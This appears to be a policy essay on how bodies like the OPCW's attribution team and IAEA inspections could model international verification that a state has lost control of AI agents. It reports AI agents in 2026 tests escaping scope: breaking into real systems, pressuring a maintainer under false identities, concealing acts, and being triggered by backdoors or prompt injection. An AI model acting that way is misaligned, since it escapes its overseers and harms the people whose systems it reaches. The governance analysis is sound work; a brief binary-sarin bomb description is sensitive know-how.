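# International attribution bodies as models for verifying a state's loss of control of AI

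## What a finding that a state has lost control of an AI must establish

An international attribution body is an organisation that governments have assigned to investigate disputed events and, in some cases, name those responsible. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a team that names the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material and facilities. Commissions of inquiry, temporary panels usually created by UN bodies, investigate alleged violations of international law. No such body has a mandate to establish whether an AI system inside a country has escaped human control.

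The gap became a practical matter in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, with little or no human direction at each step.) In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, warned in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a local failure could spread across national borders. On the same day 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call to explore an international institution that could "enable verification", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

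Suppose AI agents running in data centres in State A disrupt networks in three other countries. Hospitals in one country lose access to patient records, a port in another stops unloading, and a bank in the third suspends payments. State A's government says it controls its systems, but a rival government disputes this. The three affected governments must decide whether to cut their links to State A, offer engineers, prepare for something worse, or wait.

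A wrong choice could do great harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts emergency measures into three classes, and the most severe includes shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, with catastrophic collateral damage. The paper lists detection and verification as the first two steps in managing an incident but leaves both outside its scope, adding that the response should work even where they work poorly. That is a sensible requirement for an emergency plan within one country, but it is harder to accept when the plan means acting against another country's infrastructure on an unchecked claim. Gruetzemacher also suggests in a footnote that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect and verify than lesser ones. This is plausible, but State A's case is a lesser one, and several quite different causes would leave much the same traces.

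### Five elements of the claim

Loss of control, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines it, is a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The rival's accusation contains that and a good deal else. To make it good, an investigator would have to show that:

1. harmful or unauthorised acts occurred;
2. an AI system carried them out;
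3. no human directed them;
4. those responsible for the system cannot now reliably direct, constrain or stop it;
5. the system is tied to State A.

Forensic investigators know how to show that something happened on a network and that software agents did it, but the victims may not know they were affected. When Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, it found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations it could contact had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The count of three disrupted countries in the State A case is therefore a minimum.

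Unauthorised actions by an AI do not always cause harm, and a state can authorise actions that cause a great deal of it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents under test had taken unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source repository and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the ratio is not a failure rate for ordinary products.

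The inquiry must establish that no human directed the acts, which ordinary attribution does not require. Investigators normally trace a past act to a person, a military unit or a government, and they can stop when they find one. In State A, they would have to check every path by which an instruction could have reached the agents and find no instruction on any of them. An operator could have typed an order. Someone could also have trained a hidden trigger into the model months earlier (a backdoor), or planted text on a web page that an agent later read and obeyed (prompt injection). The absence of an order from the logs would not prove that none was given, because State A keeps the logs and somebody could have deleted the record.

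Investigators can instead look for positive evidence of how the agents got from their assigned task to the act. For example, a record might show that the agents received a harmless assignment, failed at it, and turned to an outside system to get around the problem. Investigators need other evidence to support this record. The Eurasia Review article points out that an agent's fluent explanation of its own conduct can't replace tool logs, network records and the accounts of the people affected.

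An investigator has to ask whether a human directed each act, because in some cases a single answer for the whole system would mislead. SC Media describes an evaluation that OpenAI ran with the firm Irregular, in which a fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access but did. The model exploited the real site, although a human had ordered an attack only on the fictional target.

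The claim that those responsible cannot now stop the system is difficult to establish for a different reason, which is that it describes a continuing condition that can change. A finding that a particular shell released sarin on a particular morning stays true, but a finding that A cannot stop its agents may become false within days if A's engineers identify the right machines to shut down. Because the definition depends on whether they can stop the system "reliably", no single event settles the claim. A failed shutdown may only have been a clumsy first attempt, and a successful one may have stopped only the copies that were easy to reach.

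Quiet afterwards is weak evidence too, and a model in Bouke (2026), *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, helps to explain why. Bouke writes the chance that an agent's next attempt has an effect outside its permitted scope as

e = a × b,

where a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the chance that its environment lets the try succeed. In 20 of the 22 published incidents that Bouke audited, the environment had allowed such an effect. After an incident, operators can repair the environment, which lowers b and may leave a exactly where it was. Take some invented numbers: A's agents try something forbidden in one attempt out of ten, and the repaired boundary lets one such try in a hundred through. Then e is 0.001, and the agents would get through a hundred attempts with nothing visible about nine times in ten. Where agents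 conceal what they do, records also miss some of the acts, so that estimates of a and e come out too low. Bouke cautions that the split is not a clean causal one, since what an agent tries depends partly on what the environment offers. It is enough, though, to show that a government can truthfully report that the disruption has ended while knowing little about whether it can prevent the next one.

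A finding has to specify which tie between the AI agents and State A it relies on. In the simplest case, the agents run on machines in A's territory. But anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, can run it. If the agents have copied their weights to rented servers in a fourth country, the disruption would continue even if A closed every data centre it has. The tie might then rest on the company that trained the model, the ministry that deployed it, or the place where the copies now run, and each of these could link the agents to a different country.

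### Other explanations for the same traces

State A's intelligence service may have sent the agents. To the hospital or the port, a covert state operation would look the same as a runaway system, and a service that planned ahead would have made sure there was no written order.

Or an attacker may have broken into A's data centres and set the agents to work. A has then lost control of its computers to a person, which is a serious but ordinary security breach. Human misuse looks similar but needs no break-in. An employee, or a customer with a valid account, tells the agents to do something that neither the operator nor the government wanted. In all of these cases a human directed the acts, so the rival's accusation fails on that element however much damage the agents caused.

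A malfunction that has already been contained more closely resembles a loss of control. The agents exceeded their task without being told to, and the operator has since stopped them. Everything the rival alleges was true before then, but whether it is still true depends on the kind of failure. The UN panel's brief, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length, distinguishes random mistakes, which developers can often reduce by correcting a specific fault, from cases in which a capable system's actions work together towards a goal that conflicts with its users' intentions. In those cases, better planning and problem-solving can strengthen the unwanted behaviour. A patch is a reasonable response to a random mistake, but it is much less reassuring if the system keeps a conflicting goal and will look for another way to pursue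 it.

These explanations can also be true together. In 2017 the malware NotPetya, which the British and American governments attributed to Russia's military, spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets and reached Russian firms. An AI version of this case would start as a covert operation and later become a loss of control, so an investigator who tried to choose between the two explanations would get it wrong.

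### Why State A's word cannot settle it

State A has several reasons to deny a real loss of control. Admitting it would invite lawsuits and sanctions, alert adversaries to a weakness, and perhaps give others a pretext to intervene. A's engineers may also be telling ministers that they need only a little more time to regain control.

A state may also have reason to claim falsely that it lost control of an AI. If state A launched the attack deliberately, a malfunction is its best available cover story, and the victims may be tempted to accept it because it lets them avoid deciding whether to retaliate. A's rival isn't neutral either, because it gains from making A look reckless whether or not A is.

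State A may also be sincere but mistaken. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security vendor Mitiga, lists some of the delays in detecting or confirming AI incidents in 2026. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Both companies could search their own logs, whereas a government that depends on what a company chooses to tell it will usually know less and find out later.

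### What the official definitions cover

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST (the national standards institute), the NSA (which gathers signals intelligence) and CISA (which helps to protect civilian networks and infrastructure), published voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The central term in the practices is "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order told federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence".

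National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes such an incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or secure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it, so the agencies count the results of a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives the same wording.

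| Element | Loss of control (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) | Control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA, as reported by National Law Review) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unauthorised acts occurred | Not required | Required: significant acts against the operator's limits, whether or not they cause harm |
| An AI system carried them out | In part: the system must be an autonomous AI, but it need not have done anything yet | Required |
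| No human directed them | Not required | Required: this rules out both the operator and any adversary |
| Those responsible cannot now direct, constrain or stop the system | Required, though of "humans" in general | Not required |
| The system is tied to State A | Not covered | Not covered |

The two definitions barely overlap. An agent that escapes its limits for four seconds before a monitor shuts it down has caused a control incident under the American text, but not a loss of control in the panel's sense. A system that nobody could switch off, but that has so far behaved perfectly, meets only the panel's definition. Neither definition mentions a state, which is unsurprising because the American text is for the operators of AI systems and the panel was describing a technical risk.

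Gruetzemacher adopts a stricter definition from the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026: general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The word "anyone's" excludes a system that an outside attacker is steering, since the attacker controls it. The threshold is also much higher than the panel's, so State A could meet the panel's definition for two weeks without coming close to meeting this one. Gruetzemacher also applies the definition to accidental cases, such as many agents interacting faster than humans can oversee them, so an investigator would not need to prove that an AI was working against its operators.

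The US definition's treatment of adversaries is a poor fit for State A's neighbours, though it makes sense for a company that has to decide whether its model or its security failed. An agent that nobody can now stop is just as dangerous to the hospital if a stranger's planted text set it off. The US definition would exclude the initial act, while the panel's definition would still cover the situation that followed. An international finding would do better to report separately whether a human directed the agent and whether anyone can control it now, and to allow the answers to differ.

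### Fact-finding, attribution and verification

Fact-finding establishes what happened, without necessarily naming who was responsible. Attribution identifies who or what carried out an act. Technical attribution does this by following traces from the damaged network to the machines that sent the traffic, then to the model running on them and the accounts that launched it. Legal attribution also determines whether the act counts as the state's own. Verification checks whether a state's declaration or claim about its own activities is true.

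The choice between fact-finding and verification affects who has to prove what. A's claim that it is in control calls for verification, and inspectors could ask A to demonstrate that control, for instance by halting the agents at an agreed moment while outsiders watch the traffic. The rival's accusation that A has lost control calls for fact-finding, in which the investigators carry the burden of proof. A's failure to demonstrate control would not prove the accusation, because A may have refused out of secrecy or botched the demonstration.

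Legal attribution follows the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, completed in 2001. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, such as an army or a ministry, is the conduct of the state. Article 8 extends this to a person or group acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for such control in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, which held that American funding, training and arms for the contra rebels did not make the rebels' abuses acts of the United States. An AI agent is neither an organ nor, on any ordinary reading, a person, so attribution would depend on the people and institutions behind it. If state A's army deployed the agents, Article 4 may well still apply, although no court has decided what happens when an army's software exceeds the army's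 orders. If a private company ran them and no official gave an instruction, the victims would have little basis under Article 8 for holding the state responsible, which gives a guilty government another reason to plead loss of control.

The plea does not clear A completely, because states also have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to take reasonable steps to stop harm that they know is being done to other states from their territory. The leading case is Corfu Channel (1949), which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known of them and gave no warning. State A could likewise be held responsible for agents it never sent, if it knew what they were doing and neither acted nor alerted anyone. If A truly could not stop them, it might have a defence for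 failing to do so, but it would have none for failing to warn anyone.

Each of these findings needs a standard of proof, the degree of certainty an investigator must reach before stating it. The lowest is reasonable suspicion, which justifies little more than opening an inquiry. The next is "reasonable grounds to believe", which most international fact-finding bodies use. It requires enough reliable and consistent information for a reasonable, prudent person to conclude that the event took place. The balance of probabilities (more likely than not) is higher, followed by clear and convincing evidence, and then proof beyond reasonable doubt, which criminal courts require for a conviction. The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges against a state. The gaps between these standards are uneven, and different bodies interpret the same words differently.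 In State A's case, investigators might prove beyond reasonable doubt that the hospital's network was disrupted, but only suspect that nobody ordered it.

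## Chemical attacks in Syria and the OPCW's attribution team

In Syria, governments asked one body to determine whether chemical weapons had been used and another to determine who had used them. Their investigations are probably the fullest public record of outsiders establishing what a government did on its own territory despite its denials. In one, investigators also had to ask whether Syria had lost control of its weapons, which is close to what the rival alleges about State A.

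### How the mandates changed

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the autumn of 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. A UN team working for the Secretary-General confirmed that sarin was used but had no mandate to name the attacker. International teams removed and destroyed the stockpile that Syria declared, but reports of new attacks, mostly with chlorine, began within months.

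The OPCW's Director-General responded in 2014 by setting up the Fact-Finding Mission to determine whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria. The OPCW (2024) explains that the mission's authority comes partly from the Director-General's general duty to uphold the Convention and partly from Syria, which accepted the mission and agreed its terms of reference. Syria was willing to accept a mission that did not identify those responsible for attacks.

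In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria "to the greatest extent feasible". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes this mandate as unique among the two organisations' past investigations of chemical attacks. Over two years the Mechanism attributed six attacks, four to the Syrian government and two to Islamic State (ISIL), the jihadist group that then held much of eastern Syria.

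Russia, Syria's main ally, disputed the findings against Damascus. In September 2016 Mikhail Ulyanov, the Russian foreign ministry's head of arms control, told the Russian state news agency TASS that the findings rested entirely on the accounts of opposition members and their sympathisers. Russia vetoed the renewal of the Mechanism's mandate three times in October and November 2017, and the mandate lapsed. *The End of OPCW-UN mechanism. What Stands Behind the Russian “No”?*, written for the Russian International Affairs Council by a chemist who once inspected Iraq for the UN, attributes the vetoes to concern about the quality of the investigation. It gives the example of Khan Shaykhun, a town where sarin killed dozens of people on 4 April 2017, and argues that the investigators left out interviews that contradicted their account and ignored experts who had found the satellite imagery inconclusive.

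These are fair questions for any investigator, but they cannot explain the first veto. Russia cast it on 24 October, and the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017), which covers Khan Shaykhun, is dated two days later. Russia said at the time that the Council should read the report before voting. The report blamed the Syrian government, and Russia vetoed twice more. Al-Bab (2019), a blog on Middle Eastern politics, argues that Russia had put support for the Assad government ahead of a Convention it had helped to found, and that states could now obstruct investigations elsewhere in the same way.

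The OPCW's member states then moved attribution out of the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, and into their own conference, where it has one vote. At a special session in June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify the perpetrators itself, according to the Clingendael Spectator, a Dutch foreign-policy magazine. That was 77% of the votes for and against, above the two-thirds majority the Convention requires on matters of substance. The OPCW's staff set up the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) to do the work.

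Russia and Syria called the decision unlawful. They argued that the Convention gave the OPCW no power to assign blame, that only the Security Council had that power, and that the majority had in effect amended the treaty without using the amendment procedure. The IIT's first report (OPCW, 2020) gives the legal basis for the team's work. Under Article VIII, the conference of member states may take decisions on any matter related to the Convention, and the staff must carry out the functions it delegates to them. The Convention's verification annex already requires investigators of alleged use to report anything that might identify a weapon's origin. This reading of the text is persuasive, but it is less convincing as an answer to a state that says it never agreed to such a body when it joined. The IIT's narrow powers weaken that complaint somewhat. The team makes findings of fact, and leaves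 member states to decide whether a government has broken the Convention and courts to decide whether an individual is guilty.

| Body | Created by | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Mission (from 2014) | OPCW Director-General, with Syria's acceptance | Did anyone use toxic chemicals as weapons? |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism (2015–2017) | UN Security Council | Who used them? |
| IIT (at work since June 2019) | Vote of OPCW member states | Who used them, in cases the Mechanism had left open? |

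OPCW member states voted to create the IIT but could not get the team into Syria. The Syrian government refused to recognise the decision or the team, and said it would not give the team's coordinator a visa.

### The sarin attack at Ltamenah, 30 March 2017

Ltamenah, a small opposition-held town, lay close to the front line north of the city of Hama. In late March 2017 armed groups had advanced to within 5 kilometres of Hama and could fire rockets at its airbase, and government forces were counter-attacking. The Fact-Finding Mission learned of the sarin attack on Ltamenah while investigating another at Khan Shaykhun, for which it had mobilised on 5 April (OPCW, 2017). It concluded that someone had "more than likely" used sarin in Ltamenah. By the time the IIT took over the case, the attack was more than two years old.

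The OPCW team began by writing down rival explanations. Someone could have dropped the weapon from the air, launched it from the ground, or carried it to the site and released it there. Or the attack could have been conventional, and someone could have contaminated the site afterwards to frame the government. For each explanation, the team also asked whether a chain of command had organised the operation or a rogue unit had acted alone. Throughout its first report, the team notes where evidence fits more than one explanation. For instance, light winds and a layer of cold air near the ground suited a sarin attack that morning, but they would have suited a staged one equally well. The crater was too small for a bomb full of explosive, but someone who knew the soil could have made a similar one with the right charge.

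People in the town heard an aircraft at about six in the morning and then several impacts, one quieter than the rest and with no smell or visible smoke. At least 60 people fell ill, many as they came out of the caves where they had been sheltering, but no deaths were reported. The victims shook and salivated heavily, some lost consciousness, and two health workers described pinpoint pupils, a typical sign of nerve-agent poisoning.

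The flight data came partly from networks of spotters in opposition areas, who watched for aircraft, listened in on pilots and warned people to take cover. They reported that an Su-22 jet with the code name "Quds 1" left Shayrat airbase and bombed the area at around 6:00. Other sources put the take-off at 5:36 and the return at 6:03. Shayrat is about 95 kilometres from Ltamenah, so the round trip required an average speed of about 420 kilometres an hour, which a jet can easily reach. By those times, the bombing must have happened before 6:00, because the jet could not have flown the 95 kilometres back in three minutes. Only the Syrian air force flew Su-22s in that part of the country, and no opposition group was using aircraft there.

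Metal fragments helped to establish that the government jet had dropped a chemical bomb on Ltamenah rather than an ordinary one. Munitions specialists thought it "more than likely" that seven of the fragments came from an M4000, a 350-kilogram bomb that only Syria developed and built. A membrane separates the bomb's front compartment, which holds methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF), from the rear one, which holds isopropanol and hexamine. Before take-off, a paddle pierces the membrane and mixes the contents, which react to form sarin. A small charge breaks the casing open on impact. Syria said that by November 2013 it had either destroyed its M4000s or converted them into conventional bombs and used them up. The specialists replied that a converted bomb would have left smaller, sharper fragments and thrown them further.

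Three of the parts, two filling plugs that had stayed shut and a piece of the mixing mechanism, had also protected their contents. Specialists opened them with considerable difficulty, and laboratories found a set of chemicals inside consistent with sarin made by Syria's process. For comparison, the OPCW had samples of DF from Syria's own stockpile, and three laboratories analysed five of them. One laboratory then made sarin from two of these samples and from its own DF, and the chemicals it observed correlated strongly with those from Ltamenah. Samples from Khan Shaykhun, which the attackers hit five days later, also showed significant similarities. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* describes one key component as the link between the Ltamenah sarin and the government's. The public cannot check this step because the OPCW has classified the annex containing the chemical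 analysis, but any member state, including Syria and Russia, may read it.

The chain of custody was harder to establish because other people had collected the fragments in a war zone and the OPCW received them only later. The team reconstructed the missing period from authenticated videos, location data and interviews with people who had been at the site. Two of the fragments show no corrosion in footage from 30 March but are visibly corroded in images from July. One would expect this of metal that broke open on the morning of 30 March, but not of old scrap. For the sarin attack of 24 March, also at Ltamenah, the team set one fragment aside because it could not fully confirm where the piece had been. Once material reached the OPCW, staff sealed and numbered it, split the samples and sent them with control samples to two laboratories.

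The team then tested theories that the attack was staged. The fuze had worked normally on impact and showed no damage from an added charge, which counted against the theory that someone had brought an unfilled M4000 to the site and blown it up. Another theory was that opposition fighters had collected contaminated fragments from an old Syrian test range, but at the one candidate range the team found, Syria had tested the M4000 with mustard agent, not sarin. The fighters would also have had to grease the mixing mechanism convincingly and stage the attack while a government jet was overhead, and would then have failed to secure the site for independent sampling.

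One alternative the team considered bears directly on State A, namely that Syria had lost control of its sarin or its bombs, so that somebody else could use them. The team found no information to support this, and Syria itself had undercut the explanation by insisting that its stockpile was under its full control at all times. But the records most likely to reveal a loss, such as storage logs, would have been in Syria, where the team could not go. Its information on rogue units was also limited. It had no sign that any had acted, and it judged that attacks of this kind happen only on orders from the top, but it could not establish who had given the orders. It published a finding of reasonable grounds to believe that an Su-22 of the 50th Brigade, flying from Shayrat, had dropped an M4000 bomb containing sarin.

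The IIT did all of this without entering Syria. It interviewed 20 people about the three attacks at Ltamenah that week, received information or assistance from 16 governments, used the Joint Investigative Mechanism's archives, and commissioned satellite imagery and forensic studies. In December 2019 it sent the Syrian government its four scenarios and asked for any relevant information. It drew no inference from Syria's lack of cooperation. However, readers have to take some of its evidence on trust. For example, the team cites unnamed "multiple sources" for the claim that senior officers passed orders on 21 March to former members of Syria's chemical weapons unit to prepare items for the defence of Hama.

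The chlorine attack on Ltamenah's hospital on 25 March shows how the team worked when the chemical evidence was weak. Chlorine has many industrial uses, and no single chemical in the samples could prove that somebody had released the gas or show where it came from. The team tried to retrieve the cylinder but failed, so forensic specialists worked from pictures. They estimated that the cylinder was about 38 centimetres across and the hole in the roof at least 50, and they compared dents and stains to check that the cylinders filmed inside and outside the hospital were the same one. A medical expert could not say with high confidence that chlorine had caused the symptoms. Based on the evidence as a whole, the team still attributed the attack to a government helicopter, and it gave this finding the same label, "reasonable grounds", as its much stronger finding on sarin.

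According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a member state in this way. The member states suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021.

### Douma and the dissenting inspectors

On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive against the city of Douma, near Damascus, two yellow gas cylinders hit two apartment buildings. The gas killed 43 people whom investigators later identified by name. Al-Bab reports that within three days Russia said its own team had found no trace of chlorine or sarin, and claimed that videos of the casualties were fake. This time the Fact-Finding Mission reached the site. It obtained 129 samples, 86 of them environmental and the rest from people. Its own investigators collected all but five of the environmental samples, so the gap in custody that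 had caused such trouble at Ltamenah was small. In March 2019 the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon.

Both Moscow and two former OPCW employees disputed this finding. According to an opinion piece in Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the former employees claimed in 2019 to have evidence pointing away from the government. They suggested that nobody had used chlorine gas and that somebody had placed the cylinders by hand. WikiLeaks then published internal emails and an early draft of the mission's report. José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, supported calls to hear the dissenters. The OPCW answered that both men had played peripheral roles, only in the early phase, and had lacked access to enough of the material to challenge the conclusions.

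That answer concerns the two men's standing and, even if entirely true, does not explain how a cylinder dropped from a helicopter could end up only partly ruptured in a bedroom. The IIT's report, published that January (OPCW, 2023), is a better reply because it addresses this physical question. The team commissioned cylinder drop trials, gas dispersion models, and computer simulations of the cylinders' trajectories. It compared the staging theories with the chemical data and assessed other ways the cylinders could have arrived. It also pursued lines of inquiry that Syria and other states had suggested, but found no concrete information to support them. It had 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, though Syria again refused it access to the site. It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, under the control of an elite unit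 called the Tiger Forces, had dropped both cylinders.

For more than three years, the public had to judge between leaked drafts and the OPCW's denials. An investigating body that expects challenges would do better to publish its internal disagreements, and its answers to them, with its finding. The finding did not change the situation in Syria. When the OPCW (2023) released it, Director-General Fernando Arias said it was now "up to the international community to take action".

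### The charge of bias

Syria and its allies have long accused the investigators of working towards a verdict against Damascus, but in February 2024 the team blamed ISIL for an attack. The OPCW (2024) concluded that ISIL had fired sulfur mustard, a blistering agent, into the town of Marea in northern Syria on 1 September 2015. At least six modified artillery shells had leaked a black liquid that smelled of garlic, and at least 11 named people who touched it developed symptoms. The team traced the fire to areas that ISIL held and found that no other party had the means, motive and capability for the attack. Even in this case, the Syrian government left one request for cooperation unanswered and replied to another without addressing the team's specific questions.

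The Marea finding, which blamed ISIL, shows that the team does not only blame the Syrian government. It is a rather easy test of bias, because no OPCW member supported ISIL, and a team that leaned towards Western governments could have published the same finding as readily as an impartial one. An attack by an opposition group with foreign backers would be a harder test, but the team has attributed none to such a group. This could reflect bias, but it could also reflect the fact that the government had helicopters from which to drop chemical weapons and these groups did not.

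Bias could also enter through the choice of cases. When the IIT started work, it had 33 incidents to choose from and drew up a provisional list of nine. Its published criteria were the severity of the incident, the amount of reliable information already available, and the chemical involved. These are reasonable, but the second favours attacks in places where witnesses could talk to outsiders, which they mostly could not do in government-held areas. The Marea attack was on the original list of nine, so the team did not add it later to answer its critics.

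### After the fall of Assad

Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024, while the IIT was investigating a chlorine attack on the town of Kafr Zeita. The new authorities gave the team full access to the country and handed over original documents. The OPCW (2026) describes this as the first time Syria had cooperated with any of the team's investigations. In January 2026 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that on 1 October 2016 a Syrian air force helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder. The cylinder hit a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital, and the gas injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more.

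Access clearly improved, but it is harder to say how much this strengthened the finding. The team used the same standard of proof as before. It named the unit that controlled the helicopter, but it had also done this for Douma without going there. The attack was more than eight years old by the time Syria allowed access, and the OPCW had held the cylinder since April 2017. The new government is not neutral either, since it came to power by overthrowing the accused and has as much reason to help with such a finding as its predecessor had to obstruct one. The team did consider the old government's positions but could find nothing concrete to support them.

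### How sure the investigators were

The OPCW's IIT applies the same standard, "reasonable grounds", to all its findings, and it is not a high one. In a footnote to its first report, the team describes it as akin to "reasonable suspicion" and compares it with the International Criminal Court's standard for issuing an arrest warrant. Yet the team makes a much stronger claim about its Ltamenah conclusions, which it describes as the only ones that could reasonably explain its information. A reader who saw only the official standard would underestimate the strength of the sarin finding and might overestimate that of the chlorine finding.

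The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism had a better way to show such differences. It graded evidence as overwhelming (highly convincing), substantial (very solid), sufficient (credible and reliable enough to support a finding) or insufficient, and it named a party only where the evidence was at least sufficient. The scale also made it normal to report that an inquiry had not succeeded. The Mechanism's third report covers nine cases. It named a perpetrator in three, added a fourth two months later, and left five open. The Mechanism did not keep to the scale, though. For Khan Shaykhun, its leaders wrote only that they were "confident" that the Syrian government was responsible.

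*Chemical weapons investigation mechanisms in Syria* (Albalawi and Burck, 2024) compares the four main mechanisms, using more than forty official documents. It found that bodies that named culprits did not consistently require more proof than those that only established what happened, although they used a wider range of technologies and methods. The standard of proof depended mostly on who had founded the body, and mechanisms with a UN mandate set a higher standard than those founded by the OPCW. Albalawi and Burck discuss political support and the access that investigators expected and got as likely reasons. Four cases are too few to separate these influences, and a body that expects to be denied access may well choose a standard it can meet without it. The governments that set up an AI inquiry should therefore write the standard into its mandate. If they leave the choice to the investigators,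 the amount of access that State A allows could determine how much proof they require.

### What carries over to AI

Separate mandates would suit State A's case. Syria accepted a mission that investigated only whether an attack had happened, but rejected the team that investigated who was behind it. State A might likewise let outsiders confirm that agents in its data centres had disrupted the hospital and the port, but refuse to deal with anyone who could rule on its responsibility or its control. At Ltamenah, the finding on sarin came almost two and a half years before the finding on the air force. State A's case could not wait that long, because a loss of control may still be going on. Both inquiries would have to run at the same time and report separately.

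The IIT's method of elimination also carries over. Investigators could list the rival explanations at the start (a covert operation, an intruder, an insider, a malfunction that the operator has already contained), invite State A to supply evidence for any of them, and record which evidence fits more than one. But elimination was easier in Syria, where there were few suspects because only one air force flew the jet and only one country built the bomb. Many people may have been able to give instructions to an AI agent. The IIT could also attribute the attack to the state without knowing who gave the order, whereas the accusation against State A requires showing that nobody gave one, and the IIT's evidence was weakest on the question of orders.

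AI investigations have no good equivalent of the chemical match. Sarin contains traces of how it was made, some of those traces survived inside a closed metal plug, and the OPCW had samples of the suspect's own stockpile for comparison. A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, so it doesn't show who made the copy or where it ran. An operator can also train the model a little further so that its weights no longer match exactly. Even a perfect match would identify only the model, which would narrow the search if a single laboratory held the weights but would help little if anyone could download them. Investigators of an AI incident will more often face what the IIT faced with the hospital at Ltamenah, where the samples proved little and the case depended on flight records, pictures and witnesses.

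## Nuclear inspections under cooperation and refusal

IAEA inspectors usually check whether a government has truthfully declared its nuclear material, whereas the OPCW's investigators in Syria worked backwards from an attack. Outsiders testing State A's claim to control its AI systems would have much the same job as the IAEA inspectors. They might also meet the same range of treatment, because some governments have opened their records to nuclear inspectors, others have shut them out, and Syria has done both.

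### How the agency reaches a conclusion

Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agency uses "safeguards" to mean accounting and inspection. The government declares all its nuclear material in an initial report, gives the agency the designs of its facilities, and reports later changes. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare each facility's records with the government's reports, and install seals and cameras so that they can rely on the last count until the next visit. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

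The accounting is a subtraction. For each part of a plant,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material is rarely zero, since instruments are imprecise and material sticks to pipes, so inspectors have to judge whether measurement error can explain it. They watch for a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. Losses of this size are hard to detect in a large plant. If 8,000 kilograms of plutonium pass through in a year and the measurements are off by 1%, the books could be off by 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity. Seals, cameras and frequent visits make up for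 some of this uncertainty. The IAEA (2025) sets "timeliness goals", performance targets for how often and how intensively its inspectors must check. For highly enriched uranium, the interval is one month.

Even a perfect balance covers only what the government has declared. Through the 1980s the agency verified Iraq's declared material while Iraq ran a large secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency has since put much more effort into looking for what governments leave out. Inspectors swab surfaces, and laboratories examine any uranium or plutonium particles on the swabs. Analysts study satellite images, trade records and scientific papers, and member states pass on intelligence. Many governments have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places.

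The agency may therefore conclude only that nobody diverted declared material to weapons, or it may conclude that all the country's material is in peaceful use. The stronger conclusion requires that it also found no sign of undeclared material or activities. According to the IAEA, 137 of the states it inspected in 2024 had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. It reached the stronger conclusion for 75 of them. For another 61, it vouched only for declared material because it was still evaluating whether there was anything else. Most of those 61 are under no suspicion, but checking that a state has declared everything takes much longer than checking what it has declared.

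### South Africa opens its records

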